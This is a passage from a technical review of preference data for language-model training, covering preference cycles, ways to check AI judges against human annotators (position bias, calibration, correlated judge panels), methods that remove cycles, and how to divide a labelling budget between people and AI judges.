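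Their explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so voters decide based on the few that differ. Limited attention is unlikely to be the main cause, because it would make similar models look closer than they are. The effect creates no cycles, because multiplying a log-odds by a positive number changes the size of a majority but never reverses it. The order of the leaderboard also barely changed after Bakshi and colleagues corrected for similarity. They also report that statistical models able to represent cycles were almost no better at predicting held-out votes.

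### The missing evidence on single prompts

All of these studies compare models across many prompts, but training a policy requires knowing which response to a single prompt people prefer. Pooled votes can form a cycle even when no single prompt has one. This happens, for example, if three kinds of prompt are equally common and everyone ranks three models 1, 2, 3 for coding, 2, 3, 1 for essays, and 3, 1, 2 for translation. Cycles on individual prompts can also run in opposite directions and cancel out when pooled. Xing points out this limitation, as do Bakshi and colleagues, who hypothesize that two samples from the same policy, which are the most closely related of all, may also get more one-sided votes than scores imply.

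The human datasets described earlier can't show whether human preferences form cycles. MultiPref's four votes per pair are too few to distinguish a cycle from noise, and Community Alignment records only each annotator's favourite response. PRISM and HelpSteer2 use ratings, and one person's ratings can't form a cycle because they place the responses on a single scale. No study described here has shown a majority cycle among responses to one prompt with enough human votes to rule out sampling error.

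How researchers select triples also affects the cycle rate they report. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers and describes a test for cycles among three answers to the same question. The cycle rates it reports, from 4.7% to 15.3%, are for AI judges, however. The test excludes a triple if one answer wins both of its comparisons before the third comparison is made. Such a triple can't form a cycle, so excluding it raises the rate.

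A developer could look for cycles on single prompts without buying hundreds of labels for each. The cheapest approach is to collect five votes on each pair for many triples, select the triples that show a cycle, and have new people cast five votes on each of their pairs. If the true preferences resemble the 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 example, the same cycle will reappear 11% of the time. If the population has a 60–40 cycle, it will reappear 32% of the time. For 100 such triples, the second round takes 1,500 labels, or \$1,950, and the expected number of repeats is 11 in the first case and 32 in the second. A result in between would suggest that some of the cycles are real, and it would be worth collecting more votes on those triples before training on them.

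The same people should judge all three pairs in a triple, in random order and with other items in between. If most individuals give consistent rankings but the majority preferences form a cycle, the cause is disagreement between people. If many individuals' own preferences form cycles, the developer should first check whether those people have stable preferences. How the policy should handle a real cycle is a separate decision.

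## Checking an AI judge against human annotators

An AI judge could supply the votes that human datasets lack, hundreds per pair if necessary, for less than a cent each. With a few hundred human labels, a developer can check whether those votes resemble people's. The checks below start with the judge's agreement with individual annotators, then test it with both presentation orders, repeated sampling and triples of responses, and end with its calibration on pairs that divide people. A judge that agrees very well with individual annotators can still be poorly calibrated on those pairs.

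### Agreement with each annotator

Developers usually report how often a judge matches the majority label. That figure means little unless they also know how often people match one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the two directly. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
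2. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the omitted annotator.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
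5. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompting method. A developer with labels from two annotator pools should run the test on each pool separately, since the judges Jha examined agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

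### How a judge that agrees well loses the margin

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the judge picks A every time. The judge agrees with a randomly drawn person 60% of the time, while two randomly drawn people agree only 52% of the time. By this measure the judge is better than a person, and no other judge could do better on this pair. But estimating the preference probability from the judge's votes gives 1 instead of 0.6, so the margin over an even split comes out as 0.5 instead of 0.1.

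| People who prefer A | Two people agree | Majority-following judge agrees with a person | True margin | Margin in the judge's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 0.45 | 0.5 |

If a share $p$ of people are in the majority, a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person more often than another person does, by $(1-p)(2p-1)$. This apparent advantage is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when people split 75–25, and it disappears when they are unanimous.

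The alternative annotator test also favours a judge that always sides with the majority. With three annotators, 100 pairs where people prefer A 60–40, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, such a judge typically clears the threshold by four standard errors. A judge that picks A 60% of the time, as people do, clears it by only two and might fail. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account, and that variant is the better choice here.

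In training, the lost margin raises the probability of A from 73% to 99.3% in the earlier two-response example with a penalty of 0.1. The single GPT-4 judge in AlpacaFarm, whose labels varied far less than a crowd's, had much the same fault.

### Both presentation orders

The second check is to show the judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* and counted how often the two answers contradicted each other. A tie in one order and a winner in the other also counted as a contradiction. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. Random error alone cannot explain the last figure, because a judge without position bias would contradict itself on at most two thirds of pairs, the rate it would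 reach if it gave each of its three possible answers with equal probability.

Position bias matters more when the responses are alike. SAGE, the test suite that Feng and colleagues built, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version they all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is closer to preference training, where one policy writes both responses. Every one of the thirteen judges did much worse on the hard version:

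| Judge | Contradictions, easy | Contradictions, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged answers to a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that people are inconsistent too and may not be a reliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could rely on memory. This means that two people who firmly prefer different answers are counted as a contradiction. If every student had been perfectly consistent and opinion had split 79–21 on every pair, the contradiction rate would still have been 33%. The AI judges' figures measure how often a single model contradicts itself, so the table doesn't show that Gemini-2.5-Pro is more consistent than a person.

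The usual remedy is to average the two orders. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the judge picks response $i$ when it comes first and $p_{ji}$ for the probability that it picks $j$ when $j$ comes first. The corrected preference for $i$ is

$$p'_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{ij} + 1 - p_{ji}\big)$$

Averaging a judge's preferences over both response orders correctly gives 0.5 for a judge that always picks the first response, but it can also make position bias look like human disagreement. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second, the average is 0.6, the same as for a population divided 60–40. The developer should keep both numbers and treat the pair as undecided by the judge if the two probabilities are far apart.

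Shuffling the order once per pair is a weaker remedy. It removes the bias on average across a dataset, but the order can still affect each individual label.

### Repeated sampling

A developer can estimate the judge's preference probability for a pair of responses by asking it to compare them many times in each order. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, has to be above zero, or the answers will be nearly identical. If the true probability is 0.8, about 64 samples give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. With open-weight models, the developer can instead read the probability directly from the model's output.

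An AI judge can contradict itself in the same way on every run, or give answers that fit together within a run but change between runs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary judges. One answers every comparison from a new random ranking on each run, so its answers never form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), but the ranking is worthless. The other repeats the same cycle every time. In the paper's experiments, three language models compared people waiting for homelessness services and patients in emergency departments. Llama's answers always contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Repeating single comparisons therefore can't replace checking triples for cycles.

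### Cycles in judges' answers

Pokharel and colleagues count cycles with a measure from classical statistics, the coefficient of consistency. If the judge has compared every pair among $n$ responses, without ties, and response $i$ has won $s_i$ comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The coefficient is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number that $n$ responses allow. For four responses, $T_{\max}$ is 2. If one response beats the other three and those three form a cycle, $T$ is 1 and $\zeta$ is 0.5, even though there is a clear winner. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would also average 0.5 with four responses, but only 0.06 with 50. A value of $\zeta$ therefore needs to be compared with the chance average for the same number of responses.

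Published cycle rates need such a baseline too, because they count different things:

| Source | Judge | Unit | Units with a cycle | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Three responses | 4–8% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three responses | 21–23% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Four responses | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four responses | 8.2% | 62.5% |
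| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, mathematics | Ten responses | 38% | Almost 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, programming | Ten responses | 64% | Almost 100% |

The first two rows are from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), the next two from *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o's 64% is not directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's 8%, because it counts every set of ten responses with at least one cyclic triple, and each set contains 120 triples.

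GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is close to what random choices would produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the answers apart, so its choices reflected its biases. For GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were about twice as common when the three models that wrote the answers were similar in quality as when they differed widely. Position bias was a major cause but not the only one, because cycles remained after Xu and colleagues averaged the results from both answer orders. They found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the questions. A few appeared when they used one randomly chosen order per comparison instead of both.

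Feng and colleagues also report results that point to position bias. They count the fewest answers that would have to change for all 30 of a judge's answers on a question (15 pairs in two orders) to fit one ranking with ties. On the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Pro needed 4.1 changes per question. Each pair that got contradictory answers in the two orders requires at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures are 6.7 and 6.5. Once a developer has dealt with the order effect, these judges have few contradictions left.

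A low cycle rate can also result from indecision. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B picked the better response in 85.7% of the comparisons it decided and had cycles in 6.7% of sets. A more cautious prompt reduced cycles to 2.3% of sets but also lowered accuracy to 76.8%. Liu and colleagues explain that prompts that produce more ties leave fewer preferences to form a cycle. A lack of cycles also doesn't show that a judge is right, since one that always chose the longer response would never produce any.

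Random error does not explain all of the inconsistency in models' choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, seven open-weight models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, judging each pair many times. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices violated strong transitivity by more than any single ranking with independent noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed.

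A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Gemma 4 31B needed the equivalent of about three rankings for the jokes but one for the city populations. The several rankings of jokes might reflect different senses of humour in the training data. But OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for the city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Structure in a judge's answers can therefore be error rather than a reflection of different tastes, and only labels from people can distinguish the two.

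Feng and colleagues propose a related cause called situational preference, in which the judge changes its criteria from pair to pair. When they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to all the pairs, contradictions between orders fell by 16.1%. However, a fixed rubric may also make the judge apply one standard where people hold several.

### Calibration on pairs that divide people

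A judge is calibrated if, for example, people choose response A in 60% of the pairs where the judge gives A a probability of 0.6. To check this, the developer groups pairs by the judge's probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of human votes for A. One human label per pair is enough to calculate that share, but interpreting it requires more than one label per pair.

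Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to A on each of 100 pairs, and 60% of the human labels are for A. The judge will look perfectly calibrated whether people are split 60–40 on every pair or all prefer A on 60 pairs and B on the other 40. In the second case, its probability of 0.6 doesn't reflect any disagreement among people. Collecting a second person's label on each pair distinguishes the two cases, because the two people will agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

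A quick overall test uses the earlier formula for agreement at margin $m$, $0.5 + 2m^2$, which applies to one judge asked twice as well as to two people. The votes of Banerjee and colleagues' judge had an average majority of 91.9%, so two of its votes on the same pair would agree at least 85% of the time, which implies a typical margin of 0.42 or more. If the people who labelled such pairs agreed with each other 66% of the time, the figure Feng and colleagues quote for AlpacaFarm, their typical margin would be 0.28.

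The developer should then look at the pairs that divide people most. A 2–2 vote among four annotators isn't enough to identify them, because a pair with a true 80–20 preference splits that way 15% of the time. New people should therefore vote on the selected pairs before anyone compares the human votes with the judge's choices. Four new votes on each of 100 pairs cost about \$520 at \$1.30 per vote.

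If the judge is overconfident, rescaling its probabilities helps only if they still carry some information about the margin. Suppose half the pairs divide people 60–40 and half 95–5, and the judge always gives the majority's choice 100%. Its votes are the same for both kinds of pair, so no adjustment to them can separate the two, and the best correction replaces 100% with the average, 77.5%. At a penalty of 0.1, the policy then gives the preferred response 94% of the time on every pair, when it should give it 73% of the time on the 60–40 pairs and 99% on the 95–5 pairs.

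### Why more judges add less than they seem to

Several different AI judges might disagree where people do, and might cancel out each other's mistakes, as independent voters would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested both possibilities with nine models from seven companies or model families. On most items, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each of these items had labels from 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

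If $k$ votes are equally variable and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\phi$, the variance of their mean is $1 + (k-1)\bar\phi$ times as large as for independent votes. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges would already give 1.95. No number of judges with this correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

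Using judges from different suppliers did little to reduce the correlation between them. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. On a thousand preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes and chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. Weighting the judges by their accuracy made almost no difference.

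When people split 60–40 on an item, the minority answer counts as an error here, so some of the correlation might come from judges sharing a reasonable minority view. But that can't explain all of it, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Disagreement among the judges was also a poor guide to disagreement among people, with a correlation of only 0.30. A 9–0 vote by the judges is therefore weak evidence that a preference is correct, and even weaker evidence that people are unanimous about it.

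Panels make the answers slightly more consistent. In Feng and colleagues' tests, three strong judges voting together contradicted themselves on 24.5% of the hard pairs, against 25.0% for the best of the three. Debates between copies of one model usually made the answers less consistent. Qian and colleagues weight each judge by how well a single ranking explains its answers, and they learn the weights without human labels. On a summarisation benchmark, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505, but the best of the eight judges alone had reached 0.504. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that the weighting doesn't remove a bias shared by most of the judges, such as a consistent preference for longer responses.

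### Repairs that remove cycles

The simplest way to avoid cycles is to have the judge score each response separately. But on the hard version of SAGE, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its own pairwise choices only 41.5% of the time. Other researchers still use pairwise comparisons but delete those that don't fit a ranking. Three such methods assume a cycle is a mistake.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cleaning the data used to train a judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compares 14 models' answers to each question in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If its two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie. Within each group of answers connected by a cycle of preferences, the method ranks the answers by their number of wins and deletes every label that conflicts with the ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data.

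Yu and colleagues trained small judges on the full and the cleaned data. Cleaning reduced the share of answers involved in inconsistent preferences from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of the labels had no comparable effect, so the improvement depended on which labels were removed. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance with about 650 test questions. The 64.3% also overstates the share of answers in true cycles. If A beats B but both tie with C, ELSPR counts all three answers as inconsistent, although a person who can't detect small differences would make the same judgments.

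Liu and colleagues' topological-consistency method works during training. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses and a judge compares every pair. The method builds a ranking step by step, putting responses with no losses at the front and responses with no wins at the back. If there are neither, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses. It then discards the comparisons that conflict with the ranking. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining comparisons, rescaled so that the rewards for each prompt have the same average and spread.

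In a perfect cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the three responses tie and the method has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it puts A first, it discards C's win over A, and the rewards before rescaling are 1, 0 and −1. If A had beaten both B and C, and B had beaten C, the rewards would have been 2, 0 and −2. Rescaling makes the two sets identical, so the policy receives the same training signal from a cycle as from a clear ranking. A reward based on win rates would have treated the three responses in the cycle equally.

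Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B five times with each method and had GPT-4.1 score the results on Arena-Hard. Their method averaged 52.9%, win-rate rewards 51.6%, and scores from the Hodge decomposition 52.5%. The standard deviations were about one point, so the method's advantage over win rates is borderline and its advantage over Hodge scores is negligible. The result against Hodge scores matters because they smooth out cycles without deleting any comparisons. In simulations, 85% of the comparisons that the method discarded were errors, but the simulations gave the responses a true ranking, so every cycle had to contain an error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard valid preferences where cycles are genuine.

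The third method, PGED, merges the preferences of several judges before removing cycles. Hu and colleagues called it GED in their preprint and renamed it in the published version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026). For each pair of responses, PGED adds up the judges' votes for and against. It then searches for the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight that can be removed to eliminate every cycle, using an approximate algorithm because an exact solution would take too long to compute.

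Hu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true order with high probability if each judge's answers are an independent, noisy copy of that order and each judge errs less than half the time. Kohli's results contradict the independence assumption. The guarantee also requires many judges. For ten fully ordered responses and judges that err on 20% of pairs, it takes 167 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the order, though the method may work with fewer.

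In the experiments, three small judges chose the best of ten answers to each question. The average score over five benchmarks was 56.1% with cycles removed, 54.9% without removing them, and 53.7% with simple voting. Four of the five benchmarks consist of programming, mathematics or other problems with checkable answers. The assumption that cycles reflect mistakes is safest on these tasks, because if one answer is right and another wrong, a cycle must contain a mistake.

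### When a cycle reflects real disagreement

Suppose three judges each perfectly reproduce one of the three annotators in the earlier cycle. PGED has to delete one of the three two-to-one majorities, although no judge has made a mistake. If it deletes C's win over A, the ranking puts A first and no longer shows that two of the three annotators prefer C to A. A policy that always produces A still loses two out of three comparisons against a policy that always produces C.

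The damage depends on the size of the majority that the method deletes. If people prefer A to B and B to C by 60–40, and C to A by 55–45, deleting the last preference ranks A first, and A loses only 55–45 to C. But the method can find the smallest majority only if the judges' votes preserve the margins. Judges that always follow the majority would vote unanimously on all three pairs, and the method might then delete one of the 60–40 preferences.

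Nobody has yet shown a majority cycle among human preferences on a single prompt, so this loss may be rare. But removing cycles would bias the data even if every cycle were a false one produced by a small sample. Cycles, real or false, appear mostly among responses of similar quality, so a filter would delete comparisons from closely matched triples far more often than from others, and the remaining data would make people look more decided than they are.

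A developer can sort preference cycles by cause before deleting any. Cycles that disappear when the judge's preferences are averaged over repeated samples in both presentation orders were noise or position bias, and the averaged probabilities can replace the original labels. If a cycle persists, the judge should next apply one fixed set of criteria to all three pairs. Cycles that remain should go to human annotators, with the same people judging all three pairs. If people agree on a ranking, the judge was wrong and their labels should replace its own. If the majority preferences form the same cycle, and a second, independent group reproduces it, the comparisons should stay in the data with their measured probabilities.

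## Dividing the labelling between people and AI judges

A developer who has checked a judge still has to decide which labels to buy from it and which from people. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human comparison on helpfulness costs as much as about 127 synthetic ones, so the simplest plan is to buy only AI labels. They tried this, and also tried training on mixtures of human and AI labels, but the mixtures did badly. Other groups have had better results using small numbers of human labels to correct or direct the AI labels.

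### The same budget spent on people or on AI

Banerjee and colleagues gave each source the same dollar budget, whereas earlier work had given each the same number of examples. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on helpful conversation and on summarising Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred response in every pair (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then went through DPO on the same pairs with $\beta = 0.1$.

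The human pairs came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's TL;DR for summaries. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a conversation or a post in the voice of a random persona, then two candidate responses, and Qwen-3-32B chose between them. The judge's 32 votes per pair made up nearly all of the cost. On helpfulness, writing the conversations cost \$15.56 and judging them cost \$1,052.67, so a developer who needed only one vote for each order of the two responses would pay less than a tenth of a cent per pair.

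Both sources had budgets of \$100, \$200, \$300, \$400 and \$1,000. The human data also had a \$13,000 tier of 10,000 pairs, because \$1,000 buys too few human-labelled pairs for useful training.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending on helpfulness and the first \$100 on summarisation. Further spending hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at \$1,000, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that additional pairs from one small generator and one judge contain little new information.

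Human data required far more spending than synthetic data. On helpfulness, policies trained on HelpSteer3 performed much like the untrained models at budgets up to \$1,000. At \$13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data was still behind synthetic data for all three models at \$13,000. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human-labelled pairs and took about 6,000 pairs, or \$7,800, to recover. Some of that drop may come from the summaries themselves rather than from people's judgments of them, because the first stage of training imitates the preferred summaries.

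Each mixture also had a budget of \$13,000, with 95% to 99% spent on human data. Even so, the 95% split on helpfulness contained about 9,500 human pairs and 64,000 synthetic ones. Nearly every mixture had a lower average win rate than the better source alone. For Llama on summarisation, the best purely synthetic policy reached 72%, the purely human one 59%, and the mixtures between 52% and 56%. The missing human pairs can't explain the lower win rates, because each mixture kept at least 95% of them.

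Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing human and synthetic data dilutes the better source, but the lengths of the summaries indicate that the policies trained on mixtures didn't learn a blend of the two styles. Policies trained on human data wrote 213 tokens on average and those trained on synthetic data wrote 92, while those trained on mixtures wrote only 37.

### How far the result reaches

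The win rates came from an AI judge, which two of the authors checked on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one author 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. Kohli found that judges from different companies tend to share errors. A policy trained on Qwen's choices may therefore have had an advantage with this judge that it would not have with people.

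The synthetic data had another advantage on helpfulness because Banerjee and colleagues modelled its format and length on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which also supplied the test prompts.

The human datasets were uneven. TL;DR dates from 2020. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Even after filtering, policies trained on it did worse than the untrained models. The paper's results section describes the Anthropic data as a source of training pairs, but its appendix describes it as test data only.

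Banerjee and colleagues estimated the human price by dividing the \$60,000 that another project had paid its crowdworkers by the number of conversations collected. Their conclusions held at any price from \$1.00 to \$1.60, but real prices vary more than that. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put their own cost at \$0.10 to \$0.70 per pair. At \$0.10, the 10,000 pairs in the top human tier would cost \$1,000, the same as the top synthetic tier.

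The experiment is good evidence that a developer with \$1,000 and a choice between existing human datasets and fresh AI labels should train on the AI labels. It is much weaker evidence of the value of a human judgment itself, because the prompts and responses changed along with the labels.

### Correcting biased AI labels with a small human sample

A few hundred human labels are too few to train on, but they can show how far a judge's labels are off. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this into DPO. Survey statisticians have used the same idea since the 1970s. It works as follows:

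1. The judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs, and the developer calculates the DPO loss on them as usual.
2. People label a small set of $n$ pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs.
3. For each pair in the small set, the developer calculates the loss twice, once with the judge's label $\hat z_i$ and once with the human label $z_i$. The average difference estimates how much the judge distorts the loss.
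4. Training minimises the loss from the large set minus this estimated distortion.

With $\ell$ for the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi;\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i) - \ell(\pi; z_i)\big]$$

where the first sum runs over the large set and the second over the small one. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if both sets contain the same kind of responses. If the human-labelled responses came from another model, the weight is larger for pairs that the large set's model would have been more likely to write.

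Suppose a policy chooses between a long and a short answer and treats all prompts alike. The judge picks the long answer in 90% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 further pairs labelled by both, the judge picks it 88% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge overstates the preference for length by 30 points, so the corrected share is 90 − 30 = 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, minimizing the loss on the raw labels multiplies the policy's odds of giving the long answer by about 3.5 billion. With the corrected share, it multiplies them by 58.

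The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't make 400 human labels as informative as 10,000. If the judge and the people disagree on 36% of the 400 pairs, the corrected share has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the average of the 400 human votes alone. AI labels add precision only if they predict how people will vote on each pair. If the judge disagreed with people on only 10% of pairs, combining its labels with the 400 human labels would give about the same precision as 900 human labels alone.

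On pairs that divide people, nearly all the information about the population comes from the human votes. When people split 60–40, even a judge that always sides with the majority contradicts 40% of individual votes. If the majority prefers the long answer on half of these pairs, the corrected estimate has 60% more variance than the average of the human votes. Replacing the judge's votes with calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the variance, but only to 4% below that of the human average. The AI labels are still useful for training, because 400 human labels are too few to train a policy to answer thousands of different prompts.

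Xia and colleagues tested the correction on summaries, dialogue and film reviews. For the summaries, they gave the judge an artificial preference for length, after which it agreed with the target labels only 63.1% of the time. They then varied how many of 14,764 prompts had target labels:

| Share of prompts with target labels | Ordinary DPO on pooled labels | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
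| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 81.6% | not needed |

The figures are win rates against reference summaries, with an uncertainty of about one point. The correction closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to a policy trained entirely on target labels. GPT-6 Luna, a judge not used in training, also preferred the corrected policies, but by only 0.4 points at the 5% level and 2.2 points at the 20% level.

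Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the target labels for summaries and dialogue, and it also produced the win rates in the table. None of the target labels came from people hired for the study. One model's labels are much more consistent than a crowd's, so the correction would be noisier with human labels. The experiment shows that the method can undo a known bias relative to a stable target, which is a necessary first step.

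A second method by Xia and colleagues drops the Bradley–Terry model and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's, again subtracting the judge's measured bias. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as judge, but did not raise it with GPT-6 Luna. Adding a term based only on the target labels raised the win rate to 75.8%. That term also halves the effective KL penalty, so part of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

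### Sending the right comparisons to people

Human labels can also replace AI labels where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a routing system that learns which comparisons to send to people and which to a language model.

Sending hard pairs to people can remove more errors than sending them pairs chosen at random. Suppose an AI judge picks the majority's choice on 95% of 800 easy pairs but only 60% of 200 hard ones, which leaves 120 wrong labels. If human labels were always right, having people label 200 random pairs would reduce the errors to 96, while having them label the 200 hard pairs would reduce the errors to 40.

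But human labels aren't always right in this sense. If the hard pairs are hard because people split 60–40 on them, one person's label contradicts the majority on 80 of the 200, as often as the judge's did, and the total stays at 120. Sending each pair to one person corrects the judge's mistakes but doesn't help with pairs on which people disagree, which need several labels each. A developer who routes by difficulty should therefore find out whether the pairs are hard for the judge or divide people too, for example by collecting five votes on a sample of the routed pairs.

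Disagreement between models is one signal for deciding which pairs people should label. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured the variance of their predictions on new pairs. The models' average prediction matched the reference label for 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the lowest variance, but only 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. Labelling the highest-variance tenth would therefore uncover errors in 40.6% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for pairs chosen at random.

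Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies to produce disputed comparisons. The first writes a response and earns more reward when the five models disagree less. The second sees that response and writes an alternative to make them disagree as much as possible. Because the first keeps adapting, the second cannot rely on the weaknesses of a fixed opponent. The table compares their output with that of the untrained policies. A comparison counts as flagged if its variance would place it in the top tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons.

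| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged comparisons | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Comparisons both flagged and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Error rate among flagged comparisons | about 44% | 29.7% |
| Error rate among all comparisons | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The trained policies produce twice as many flagged errors per comparison generated as the untrained policies. But labelling a comparison costs much more than generating one, and a person who labels a flagged comparison is more likely to find an error if it came from the untrained policies. (The 44% is 4.4% divided by 10.0%.) A developer who pays by the label therefore seems better off with the simpler approach of sampling ordinary responses and sending people those on which the ensemble disagrees most.

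A language model supplied the reference labels here, so an "error" is a label that differs from that model's. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting these errors improves the preference models. An ensemble also can't flag mistakes that all its members make.

### Choosing whose labels to buy

If the policy should serve people with different tastes, a developer must also decide whose labels to buy. An AI model may predict some people's preferences much better than others', and spending the budget to raise average accuracy can fail to improve predictions for the people it predicts badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) to address this.

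The method starts with a small model that reads a profile of each person and predicts the probability $\hat p$ that this person prefers the first of two responses. Three stronger models make their own predictions, and their average $\hat\mu$ stands in for the unknown truth. The expected error of the small model's prediction is then

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2$$

If the small model outputs 0.9 and the others average 0.4, the expected error is 0.49. If all of them output 0.5, it is 0.25. WAPA chooses the first case for labelling, where the small model is confident but probably wrong, while a method that looked only for uncertainty would choose the second.

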